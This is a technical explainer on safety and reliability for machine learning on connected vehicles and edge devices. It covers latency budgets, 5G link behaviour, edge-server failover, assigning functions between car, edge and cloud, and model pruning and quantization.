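# Safety and reliability of machine learning on connected devices: AI with the Internet of Things, edge computing and 5G

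## How learned systems on connected devices are built

Machine learning on connected devices is the use of trained models in machines that sense and act in the physical world and exchange data over a network. Driverless cars are the most demanding example on public roads. Other examples are roadside cameras that count traffic and controllers that set the length of a green light. Such devices are part of the Internet of Things, the wider collection of ordinary equipment, from electricity meters to signal cabinets, fitted with sensors, a small computer and a connection. This field differs from machine learning in a data centre mostly in the consequences of a mistake. A wrong output in a car becomes a movement within about a second, before anyone has time to check it.

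A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a junction with traffic signals when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The car moves 13.9 metres every second, or 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. A camera on a pole overlooks the junction, and a 5G mobile network covers the area.

### From the camera to the brakes

The car's camera records an image, typically a few dozen times a second, and sends it to an onboard computer. This computer is an edge device, meaning that it runs a model where the data is produced. Its software cleans and aligns the sensor data and works out where the car is on its map. A perception model then turns the pixels into a list of objects with positions and speeds, including a pedestrian moving into the lane. A planner predicts what each road user will do next and chooses a path and a speed. Finally, a controller converts the chosen speed into brake pressure.

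Running a trained model on new input like this is called inference. The model was trained earlier in a data centre, where an algorithm adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs fitted a very large set of examples. Those numbers normally stay fixed in the car, so the car does not learn from the pedestrian. At most, it uploads a recording, and the operator later sends an improved model through the network as an over-the-air software update.

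Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, outlines its driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Lidar measures shape and distance with laser light, radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog, and cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights. A second network predicts how other road users will behave and generates possible paths for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each path before the car follows it. This layer is a runtime monitor, a component that observes a model in operation and can reject its output. A slower model, trained on language as well as images, supplies hints about strange scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo judges models of this kind too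 slow for real-time control.

A system's latency is the time between an event in the world and the system's response, and each stage adds to it. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed the stages on a full-size car with seven cameras and a lidar, running the open-source driving software Autoware.

| Stage | What it does | Mean time | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
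|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Cleans and aligns sensor data | 91 ms | 1.3 m |
| Localization | Finds the car on its map | 31 ms | 0.4 m |
| Perception | Detects and tracks objects | 281 ms | 3.9 m |
| Planning | Chooses a path and speed | 119 ms | 1.7 m |
| Total | | 522 ms | 7.2 m |

Passing messages between programs on the same computer took about 369 of the 522 milliseconds, a delay unrelated to the model's quality. Slow cases matter more for safety than the mean, and He and Shi give a 99th-percentile total of 1,037 ms. That figure is the sum of the four stages' separate 99th percentiles, as if every stage were slow on the same frame, so the true total is probably lower.

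Their measurement also started after the sensors had delivered their data and stopped before anything mechanical moved. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) gives rough figures for these two missing delays from remote-driving tests, estimating by subtraction about 120 ms for the camera and 270 ms for the steering to respond. Adding these to the 522 ms gives roughly 0.9 seconds, or 12.7 metres, before the car reacts. Hard braking on a dry road then takes about another 14 metres. The sum combines figures from two research vehicles and mixes steering with braking, and a commercial car may well be faster, but it gives a sense of scale for judging any further delay.

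*SWIFT* (2026) tested the effect of delay in simulation by holding back a driving model's commands while keeping the model itself unchanged. The model's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, was 75.6 with a delay of 100 ms, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with one second. The test was harsher than delay alone because the simulated car made each new decision only after the last one had taken effect. The score would probably drop less for a car that processes several frames in overlapping stages.

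Which step takes the most time depends on the size of the model. On the miniature vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a small network took 2.5 ms of the median 59.5 ms from camera to motor, and moving the data took most of the rest. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of a large driving model on a real vehicle's computer. The median time from the newest frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds, which exceeded the limit of 1.2 seconds. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 21 metres in 1.50 seconds.

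### What the network can add

The car can do all of the above alone. A connection lets other machines and people contribute, but the car then depends on each of them.

A roadside camera may see a cyclist whom a parked lorry hides from a car. Combining what several vehicles or roadside units sense into one picture is called cooperative perception. To use the camera's report, the car has to rely on the camera still pointing in the direction recorded on the map, the two clocks agreeing, and the message being genuine. It also has to allow for the report's age. If the report is a tenth of a second old, another car travelling at 50 km/h will be 1.4 metres from its reported position.

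Edge computing means processing data, such as the roadside video of the cyclist, close to where it is collected. The model runs either on the device itself or on an edge server, a shared computer near the devices, often at a mobile base station. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes the "City Brain" traffic system in Hangzhou, China, where servers near the junctions detect vehicles in the video and pass only compressed summaries upwards. An edge server can run a larger model than a camera or a car can. But it serves many devices at once, so it may slow down when a junction is busy, which is when its answers matter most.

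The link between car and server would be 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which offers higher data rates and shorter delays than its predecessor. Everyone in range still shares a limited radio capacity. Delay varies with signal strength, with the number of users and as the car moves from one base station to the next. The car would also depend on a network operator and on the power supply to the operator's masts.

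The cloud is further away, in large data centres that many customers reach over the internet. It suits work that can wait, such as training models, storing recordings, building maps and managing the fleet. The new risk in depending on it comes less from delay than from how widely errors can spread, since a bad map or model can reach every car.

Some systems also include a person. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, whereas in remote driving the person steers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars ask for help in specific situations and may reject the answer. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was about 150 ms from centres in the United States and 250 ms from centres abroad. Because the person also needs time to look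 at the scene and decide, remote assistance can help with a blocked lane but is too slow for reacting to a pedestrian at the kerb.

The car's reliability in rejecting bad advice is open to dispute. After a 2026 inquiry into seven operators, Senator Markey's office reported that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice. The office also reported that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this claim.

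The car's on-board chain is much more mature than the city systems around it. The on-board chain is in commercial service, with more than 200 million driverless miles at Waymo alone. For the city systems, *Edge AI for Smart Cities* (2025), a survey of 241 papers and reports, concludes that applications "remain at an experimental stage". Most of the studies were small or ran in simulation, and few tested bad weather, network disruption or hardware failure. Sen and Dasgupta are more optimistic and treat edge AI as already deployed across cities, vehicles and hospitals. Both can be right, since a system can be in daily use without published evidence of how it behaves when a link drops, which is the evidence a safety decision needs.

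### Safety is not the same as reliability

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is doing the intended job consistently for as long as users need it. A car that stops at every doubtful shadow will rarely hit anybody, so it is safe in that narrow sense, but it is useless as transport. A car can also be reliable but unsafe if it makes the same dangerous choice whenever a given situation comes up.

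A stationary car can do harm if it stops in the wrong place. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. In July 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of such interference. Its letter (NHTSA, 2026) lists cars that blocked ambulances, drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and cones. California has gone further and will penalise companies whose cars obstruct first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). So when our car cannot continue at the junction, it matters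 where it stops and how soon someone can move it.

### When nothing is broken

A fault is a defect or disturbance in hardware, software or a link that can lead to a wrong output. Examples include a cracked lens, a flipped bit in memory and a lost message. A performance gap is a dangerous output that occurs because the model does not handle the situation, even though nothing in the system is broken.

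Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 looks like a clear case of a defect in how a system is designed to behave. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The report names no failed component and lists the defect in all 3,791 recalled vehicles, which makes sense only if the defect lies in the design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of the same kind, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

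Engineers have good methods for finding broken parts, and nearly all of them look for a deviation. A checksum shows whether a message changed on the way. A regular "heartbeat" signal shows that a program is still running, and two computers doing the same calculation can compare results. None of these methods would have caught the problem on the flooded road, because the image was intact, the programs were running, and a second computer with the same model would have produced the same result. Failure rates are little help either. A laboratory can measure how fast a brake pump wears out, but a performance gap shows up only in certain situations, so its rate depends on how often they occur on the road. Evidence about performance gaps therefore has to cover those situations.

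That is partly why developers define an operational design domain, the set of road, weather, traffic and connectivity conditions for which they designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body, gives the usual industry definition and adds time of day and geography as typical limits. ISO's standard 34503 (2023) sets out how to describe such a domain. Our car's domain might be mapped city streets at speeds up to 50 km/h, in rain but without standing water, and with or without 5G. A related definition from BSI (2023) separates the design domain from the real conditions where the system will operate, some of which may lie outside it.

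A written limit on a self-driving car's operating conditions protects people only if the car can detect when it has crossed that limit. According to guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within its specified conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. As an interim remedy for the floods, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

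A model also has undocumented limits. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. Our car can be well inside its design domain and still encounter a new style of temporary sign, or low sun on a wet road at an angle that is rare in the training recordings. Replacing a camera with one whose colours differ slightly can also cause a shift. Some shifts are harmless, but the model's output may not show which ones are, because its confidence scores come from the same training.

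### Small computers, unsteady links, identical copies

Putting learned models on connected devices creates three difficulties that keep returning, and they tend to make each other worse.

Connected devices have limited power and computing capacity. *Edge AI for Smart Cities* describes graphics modules that run complex vision models but are expensive and use a lot of electricity, hobbyist computers that struggle with heavy tasks, and microcontrollers that can run only simple models. Cars have far more computing capacity, but Waymo still finds its best models too big for the vehicle, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. The smaller models used on the road need their own tests because they differ from the ones that did best in the laboratory.

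A connected car's link may be fast on average but deliver nothing for a second while the car passes behind a building. The median delay doesn't show how much longer the slower half of the messages took. Sen and Dasgupta conclude that devices need to be able to operate on their own because links are unstable.

Devices that run the same software share its weaknesses, so one cause can make many of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Seven such errors by human drivers in one region on one day would be a strange coincidence, but a weakness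 shared by the 3,871 recalled cars and a few similar sites are enough to cause them. Shared software also helps with repairs, and Waymo had new software in every driverless vehicle within two weeks of starting the update.

A network failure or an unfamiliar situation can make hundreds of identical driverless cars send requests for help to a few dozen people at the same moment. If the network is the cause, those requests have to travel over the failing link. Large groups of driverless cars have already come to a standstill in San Francisco and Wuhan.

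A team that wants to put our car on the road therefore has to start with the network. It decides which functions may rely on 5G and which must work without it, because that determines how much the on-board computer has to do. Next it fits the model to that computer and protects the device against heat, wear and faults. It makes sense to add what other vehicles and roadside units see, or to let a learned controller run the traffic signals, only after these steps. The team also needs a way to detect trouble in operation and bring the car to a safe state, first for one vehicle and then for a whole fleet in trouble at once. It has to revisit all of these questions with each update, since the update changes the system it tested. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to cover all of these steps. Teams finish it last, but they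 need to start collecting its evidence with the first decision about the network.

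## Deciding which functions may depend on the 5G connection

A driverless car carries out dozens of functions, and the team must decide which of them may depend on data received over 5G. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. List the functions, in enough detail that each has one output. "Perception" is too broad, because detecting a pedestrian and counting cars for the city's statistics tolerate very different delays.
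2. For each function, write down what the car will do if the remote input is late, if it never comes, and if it is wrong.
3. Work out how much time the function has before a delay becomes dangerous.
4. Measure the link on the real route, at busy hours, and look at the slowest messages as well as the typical ones.
5. Assign the function to the car, the edge server or the cloud, and record what takes over when the remote input fails.

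The second step decides many cases without any measurement. A car can drive on yesterday's map when an update is late, which it must be able to do anyway, but it may hit somebody if a warning about a pedestrian in the lane is late. Wrong inputs need separate thought, because a network test only catches messages that are late or missing. For example, a roadside camera that the wind has turned by ten degrees can send a wrong report on time.

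### What speaks for each location

The response time of a model in the car depends only on the car's own hardware, and the model keeps working in a tunnel or a blackout. However, it is limited to one vehicle's computing capacity and sensors. An edge server can run a larger model and combine sensor data from many devices. The cloud can use data from the whole fleet, but it is much further away.

Ergenç, Memedi and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Edge Computing*, describe obstacle detection and collision avoidance as tasks that cars can offload to nearby edge servers to get faster responses. They also call resilience the final hurdle to using edge computing in mission-critical applications, since servers overload, operators make errors, and links and power supplies fail. Moving collision avoidance to the server therefore seems unrealistic until edge systems are resilient enough to handle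 these failures. Response times also need to be measured to check that offloading is faster.

### The time budget at 50 km/h

Braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s², which is firm but gentler than an emergency stop on dry asphalt, takes v²/2a = 13.9²/12, or about 16 metres. The team adds the 12.7 metres that the car covers before it reacts, as estimated earlier from He and Shi's stage times and the Luxembourg remote-driving tests. A car working alone therefore travels 28.7 metres after the pedestrian steps out before it stops.

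If the team moves the perception model to an edge server, each image has to travel to the server, the model has to run, and a list of objects has to come back. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) timed such transfers while driving around Minneapolis. With lightly compressed video from one front camera, images took a median of 73.5 ms to cross the network, and 8.7% took more than 500 ms. Small messages in the other direction took a median of 17 ms. The table adds an assumed 50 ms for the server's computing.

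| Stage | Car alone | Edge server, typical image | Edge server, image delayed by 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms | 120 ms | 120 ms |
| Preprocessing and localization | 122 ms | 122 ms | 122 ms |
| Perception, including any transmission | 281 ms | 141 ms | 567 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 119 ms | 119 ms |
| Actuation | 270 ms | 270 ms | 270 ms |
| Total before braking | 912 ms | 772 ms | 1,198 ms |
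| Stopping distance | 28.7 m | 26.8 m | 32.7 m |

Offloading, or sending a computation to another machine, shortens the stopping distance by two metres in the typical case but lengthens it by four in the slow one. If the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, a car that does the computation itself stops just over a metre short of them. If the car offloads and the image is delayed, it is still moving at about 20 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

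By the same arithmetic, perceiving a hazard that appears d metres ahead may take at most (d − 16.1)/13.9 − 0.63 seconds, where 0.63 seconds is the time the other stages use. At 50 metres this leaves 1.8 seconds, so a half-second delay does no harm. At 30 metres it leaves 0.37 seconds, so the image has to reach the server within about 300 ms. Between 9% and 25% of the Minneapolis images would have missed that deadline. Below about 25 metres no time is left, and the car can only reduce the speed of the impact.

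A team could also run a detector in the car and act on whichever answer comes first. This is a sound design, but the car still needs a capable on-board computer, so offloading doesn't save hardware, which is the usual reason for doing it. For functions that may have to brake the car, running both detectors is the only form of offloading that this budget allows. A slow on-board model is a problem for the device itself, but it doesn't change this conclusion, because the network's slow cases are even slower.

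### What the 5G standards require

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the technical standards for mobile networks, and the European institute ETSI publishes them. ETSI's *Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) covers "vehicle-to-everything" (V2X) communication, the exchange of data between a vehicle and its surroundings. 3GPP's *Performance requirements* covers the 5G system more generally, including the links from roadside equipment to a traffic control centre. The table shows the entries closest to the example car.

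| Use | Maximum latency | Reliability | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 5 ms | 99.999% | 25 Mbit/s up, 1 Mbit/s down |
| Vehicles aligning their paths in an emergency | 3 ms | 99.999% | 30 Mbit/s |
| Vehicles cooperating to avoid a collision | 10 ms | 99.99% | 10 Mbit/s |
| Vehicle and roadside unit sharing information, higher automation | 100 ms | no figure | 50 Mbit/s |
| Safety information at a junction | no figure | no figure | 0.25 Mbit/s up, 50 Mbit/s down |
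| Roadside equipment to control centre | 30 ms | 99.999% | 10 Mbit/s |

The entry for junction safety, the most important one here, has no latency or reliability figure. For empty cells, a note adds only that reliability should be "sufficient". For the roadside links, 3GPP labels its numbers as example values, not strict requirements. A team therefore can't derive its own limits from these documents and has to start from its time budget.

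The strict entries belong to ultra-reliable low-latency communication. Varga (2025), in a draft on delay in mobile networks, traces its features to Release 16 of the standards, so a network can be called 5G without having them. The latency a user experiences also includes delays outside the mobile network. 3GPP counts the radio link, the rest of the 5G system, the path to a server that may belong to someone other than the network operator, and processing on that server.

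An availability of 99.999% allows 5.3 minutes of outage a year, and the 99.9999% that 3GPP gives for roadside links allows 32 seconds. The reliability figure for remote driving measures something narrower, which ETSI defines as the probability of getting a small packet across the radio interface within a set time. A video stream of 25 Mbit/s consists of roughly 2,200 packets a second, so at 99.999% reliability one packet fails to arrive in time about every 46 seconds. The figure also excludes everything beyond the radio interface. If the radio link were available 99.999% of the time, the operator's core network 99.99% and the edge server 99.9%, and they failed at separate times, the chain would be down for almost ten hours a year. Most of the downtime comes from the least available part, which for an edge service is unlikely to be the radio link alone.

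The 5 ms limit for remote driving is also much stricter than the targets developers set. Fezeu and colleagues cite targets from the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, of 100 ms for video going up and 20 ms for commands coming down. They also report that people steer reasonably well when the video delay is under 100 ms and find it nearly impossible above 500 ms. In the Luxembourg tests, the whole loop from the remote steering wheel to the picture of the car's response took about 500 ms. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* attributes only about 25 ms of this to the network, 15 for the video and 10 for the commands. Eliminating the network delay would have saved 35 centimetres of travel at 50 km/h. Replacing 4G with 5G shortened the median loop from 516 to 498 ms. However, the car was parked with steady reception, and most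 problems with a mobile link occur while the vehicle is moving.

### What drive tests found

The most detailed measurements of video sent from a moving car come from Minneapolis. Fezeu and colleagues drove three city loops of 4 to 6 km about 70 times over six months, at rush hour and in the afternoon. They used phones to send recordings from a research vehicle's sensors to a server in the same region, with a round-trip time of 37 ms. Most results come from one operator, T-Mobile. A production car with roof antennas might do better than the phones.

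Mobile networks favour downloads because most customers watch videos and few transmit them. The three operators averaged between 263 and 570 Mbit/s down but only 47 to 78 Mbit/s up. A car that relies on a server has to upload more than it downloads. The uplink can carry one or a few camera streams, but a 64-beam lidar produces 277 Mbit/s. The median lidar sweep took about six seconds to arrive, and still took two after the data was heavily thinned. On the downlink, 64% of commands met the 20 ms target.

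Delay also accumulates when the network slows down, because new images queue behind old ones in the car and each arrives later than the one before. With this queueing delay included, 29% of images from the single camera missed the 100 ms target and 11% took longer than half a second. Video-call software that adapts its data rate helped, but in one trace it took about ten seconds to react to a drop in capacity, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. A driving system should discard old images instead of delivering them late.

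In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) report newer measurements from Modena, Italy. They drove several laps at an average of 30 km/h and sent every packet over both 5G and ITS-G5, a short-range technology related to Wi-Fi that connects cars directly to roadside units. Typical delays were 18 to 20 ms for 5G and 2 to 3 ms for ITS-G5. 5G delivered nearly all packets on most of the route, but the share often fell to about 90% between tall buildings and at complex intersections.

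These results probably overstate 5G's performance a little. Few Italian customers used the network, so the test car had little competition for capacity, and the map has no data points where the signal was too poor to log. Cauchi and colleagues conclude that remote driving is feasible with a total delay of 162 to 178 ms, most of which is the time from camera to screen. This is above the 100 to 150 ms they give as the usual target, and it omits the time the car takes to respond to a command, which was more than half of the total delay in Luxembourg.

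A moving car also keeps changing base stations. Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, recorded 48,426 of these handovers on more than 15,000 km of American roads between 2022 and 2024. The median time between handovers was about 3 to 7 seconds, depending on the operator. Much of the driving was between cities, where cars travel faster but base stations are further apart, so the time between handovers on city streets could be longer or shorter. On the route from Los Angeles to Boston in 2024, phones had a 5G connection 94% of the time with T-Mobile but only about half the time with AT&T and Verizon.

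*Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) gives 80 to 120 ms as the typical length of a handover, during which a vehicle travels 1.1 to 1.7 metres. Its own simulation of offloading to cars leaves out handovers because they last much longer than the 5 ms rounds in which it assigns tasks. This kind of omission is worth checking for in optimistic offloading studies. In Minneapolis, the delay of an image rose from 48 to 89 ms during an ordinary handover, a delay that a car can tolerate. During a cluster of handovers on one lap with three cameras, the delay climbed from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. Fezeu and colleagues often saw the phone switch to a new base station and back again within seconds while the car was turning.

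The link was worst around turns and complex intersections, like the one the example car is approaching. A team should measure at that junction, in every direction of travel, and for long enough to see rare events. To estimate the delay that one message in 100,000 exceeds, it needs at least several hundred thousand messages, and more if late messages come in groups.

A map of signal strength isn't enough to decide which of a car's functions may depend on the 5G connection. In *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) drove through urban, suburban and rural areas while connected to two operators' networks at once. They found that signal strength alone doesn't predict latency or packet loss. Signal strength shows how well the car receives the mast's signal, but the car sends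 video to the mast with a much weaker transmitter, which may already be at full power in remote areas.

### Why an average loss rate misleads

Suppose the roadside camera sends the car ten messages a second and 1% of them never arrive. The car can make up for one or two missing messages by assuming that everybody keeps moving as before. If five in a row are missing, the car gets no update for half a second, during which it travels 7 metres.

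Message failures tend to come in groups. A lorry that blocks the signal now will still be blocking it a tenth of a second later, when the next message is sent. *TARMM* (2026), a study with an indoor 5G network of five radio units, found that packets went missing in a short window right after a handover and hardly at all outside it. Five failures in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if each message failed independently. With a 1% failure rate, the calculation for independent failures gives a chance of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which at ten messages a second is about once in 32 years of continuous driving.

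The simplest description of such a link has two states. In the good state every message arrives, and in the bad state none does. At each message the link moves from good to bad with probability p and from bad to good with probability r. A bad spell lasts 1/r messages on average, so an average of five messages means r = 0.2. The link spends p/(p + r) of its time in the bad state, and setting this share to 1% gives p ≈ 0.002.

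A given run of five messages is lost if the link is in the bad state for the first message and stays there for the next four. The probability is 0.01 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.004. This is 40 million times the probability with independent losses, although both links lose 1% of their messages. The car would receive no messages for half a second or more about 30 times an hour.

This is the Gilbert–Elliott model, whose fuller version lets some messages through in the bad state. It is still a simplification because it makes very long bad spells rare, whereas a real car can stop behind a building and stay there. A team can estimate both probabilities from numbered test messages, since r is one divided by the average length of a gap. It should then compare the longest gaps in the log with those the model predicts, and rely on the log where they differ.

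### Slices, second operators and early warning

Operators can sell a network slice, a share of capacity reserved for one customer or service, which helps with congestion. When Fezeu and colleagues had two cars send lidar data at the same time, each got about half the radio capacity and the median delay more than doubled. They overloaded the network deliberately, but a queue of connected cars sending video at a junction could also overload it. In their view, slicing does not remove the network's more basic limitations, such as handovers and poor reception. Slicing also does not help when the mast has no power.

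Sending every packet through two networks is a stronger remedy. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025) describes how to do this with either two mobile operators or a mobile operator and a satellite service. The sender numbers each packet and transmits a copy over each link, so one copy can still arrive if the other is lost. If each link loses 1% of packets independently, both copies are lost once in 10,000 cases. However, Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that the two operators' problems partly coincided. Two operators may use the same mast, and a hill can block both signals. If the second link fails in one of every five cases when the first does, both copies are lost 0.2% of the time, which is twenty times the rate for independent losses.

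Duplication also doubles the traffic. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues used previously recorded data from a rural route to test a scheme that sends the second copy only when radio readings or delays get worse, and it performed almost as well as full duplication. Their radio readings arrived once a second, so a scheme that relies on them can miss a half-second gap. For the junction, a different kind of radio may be the better second link because its weak spots can differ from those of 5G. In Modena, ITS-G5 was faster than 5G for 96.7% of packets and very reliable near the roadside units, but it dropped out abruptly beyond them, where 5G kept working.

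An early warning could be as useful as a better link. One of ETSI's requirements is that the network notify an application before the quality of its connection changes. A car that receives this warning before losing the link can slow down or take another street. But the ETSI document does not cover how to predict the change or how accurate the prediction must be, so a team would have to test how often the warning comes in time.

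None of these measures covers a citywide emergency well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 took out traffic signals and mobile networks together. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars there stopped at intersections. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, which requires no network, but experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff who advise them. If they were right, the cars needed advice that normally seems optional, and the outage had made it unavailable. The second step of the procedure should therefore include checking whether the event that creates the need for remote input could also cut the link.

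### Compressed video and missed cyclists

The easiest way to make video arrive on time is to compress it more. In Minneapolis, a modern compression method, H.265, cut the share of images that missed the 100 ms target from 29% to 0.5%. At 30 images a second, about nine images a minute would still arrive late, probably in groups.

Compression discards detail that a detector may need. Fezeu and colleagues ran standard object detectors on compressed video and lidar data, and the detectors found fewer objects. At low H.265 quality, bicycles became nearly undetectable. Thinning lidar data to one point per cubic metre had the same effect on traffic cones. These losses are hard to see in the overall score because cars are large and remain easy to detect after compression. A team should therefore test each class of road user separately, with the settings that the encoder falls back to when the link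 is poor.

The test used pre-trained detectors. Compressed images are a distribution shift for a model trained on sharp ones, so retraining on compressed video might recover some of the lost performance. Combining sensors also helped. Moderately thinned lidar data together with H.265 video needed 25% less capacity than lightly compressed video alone, and detection with both sensors was much better than with cameras only. Another option is to run the detector next to the camera and send only the list of objects, which takes a tiny fraction of the capacity. This saving is a good reason to put a computer in the roadside camera, but the server can then no longer check the images, and the model has to fit on the smaller device.

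### When the edge server fails

Even with a perfect link, the server can crash. Another server then has to notice and take over, a process called failover. In *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues measured how long this takes on five servers on a fast wired network and on five small computers linked by Wi-Fi.

On the Wi-Fi machines, each server sent a heartbeat signal every 50 ms. Switching to a replacement that already had the model in memory took 3 ms, but detecting the failure took 1.5 seconds on average, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. The delay was deliberate, because on an unreliable network a missing heartbeat may only mean a lost message. In the two-state model, if a link loses 1% of messages in bursts averaging five, a controller that declares a failure after five missing heartbeats would raise about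 one false alarm a minute. Waiting for thirty, which takes 1.5 seconds, would reduce this to one every four or five hours. Faster detection therefore requires a better link to the controller, and more frequent heartbeats alone are not enough.

Failover takes up to half a second longer if the replacement first has to load the model. In another test, where the replacement was a group of small models spread over several machines, failover took about 2 seconds on the wired network and 6 seconds on Wi-Fi. The car would travel 28 metres during the wired failover and 83 metres during the Wi-Fi one.

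Failover can also make answers slower or less accurate. Edge sites have little spare capacity, so the backup often shares a machine with another service. When Gudipaty and colleagues moved one of two identical models onto the other's machine, the moved model's computing time rose by 17% and the other's by 10%. A smaller backup model ran faster, but smaller models are generally less accurate. The edge service should tell the car which model produced an answer, since evidence about the large model doesn't apply to the small one.

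The car therefore can't rely on the edge service to detect failures. It needs its own deadline for every remote answer, set from the time budget. If an answer hasn't arrived by its deadline, the car carries on without it or begins to slow down and stop.

### Assigning the functions

With these figures, the team can fill in the list for the example car.

| Function | If the remote input is late, lost or wrong | Assignment |
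|---|---|---|
| Detecting the pedestrian and braking | The car may hit somebody | Car |
| Planning a path and keeping to the lane | The car leaves its lane within seconds | Car |
| Reading the traffic signal | The car may enter on red | Car's camera, with a roadside message as a second source |
| Warning of a cyclist behind a parked lorry | The car has only its own view, or brakes for nobody | Roadside camera or edge server, as an addition |
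| Advice on a blocked lane | The car waits, perhaps in the way | Remote person, with a safe place to wait |
| Map and roadworks updates | The car uses an older or faulty map | Cloud, with the car's sensors taking priority |
| Traffic counts for the city | The statistics have a gap | Edge server |
| Training on recordings | Improvements come later | Cloud |

The cyclist's row needs the most care. A car that loses the roadside camera's warnings is as safe as one that never had them only if it passes the lorry at a speed that suits its own view. If the planner learns to drive faster whenever no warning comes, the car depends on the network and cannot tell a dead link from an empty road. The camera should therefore send regular messages that the area is clear, each with a time stamp and a short expiry, and the car should slow down as soon as these messages stop.

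Dependencies of this kind are easy to miss on paper. The team can look for them on a closed course by driving the route with the modem off, then again with artificial delays and bursts of packet loss like those it measured. If the car's behavior differs from what is in the table, some function relies on the network more than its designers thought.

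## Fitting a trained model to a small device without changing its behaviour

The example car has to detect the pedestrian with its own computer, and a roadside camera that sends object lists instead of video must run its detector on the pole. Engineers usually train such models with 32-bit numbers, on machines that draw far more power than a car or a pole can supply. To move a model to the device, the team prunes it (removes parts that contribute little), quantizes the rest (stores the numbers with fewer bits), converts the result to the format that the device's chip requires, and rebuilds the software that prepares camera images for the model. Each of these steps can change what the model detects without producing an error message.

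### Pruning

A neural network multiplies its input by millions of stored numbers called weights. Pruning usually sets the smallest weights to zero, and some devices can skip the zero weights.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, an early and influential study, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured how pruning affects accuracy on individual classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate its effect from chance differences between training runs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered mean accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, mean accuracy was still 72.6%, but the number of such classes rose to 637.

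The researchers also looked for images where the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 intact ones. The intact networks were right on only 40% of these images, against 77% overall, so pruning mostly affects cases that were already hard. Some of these cases were hard because the task was badly posed. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. In a street scene, however, a hard case such as a person half hidden by a lorry still has a clear right answer.

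Quantizing to 8 bits affected 119 of 1,000 classes, and quantizing to 16 bits affected 58. The statistical test had a 5% threshold, so about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, and the 16-bit result is hardly distinguishable from no effect. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization may be the better choice for sensitive tasks. Teams now often use it as their only form of compression.

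### Quantization

With 8 bits, a number can take one of 256 evenly spaced levels. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, give the simplest form of the calculation, which turns a value x into a whole number q:

q = round((x − min) / (max − min) × 255)

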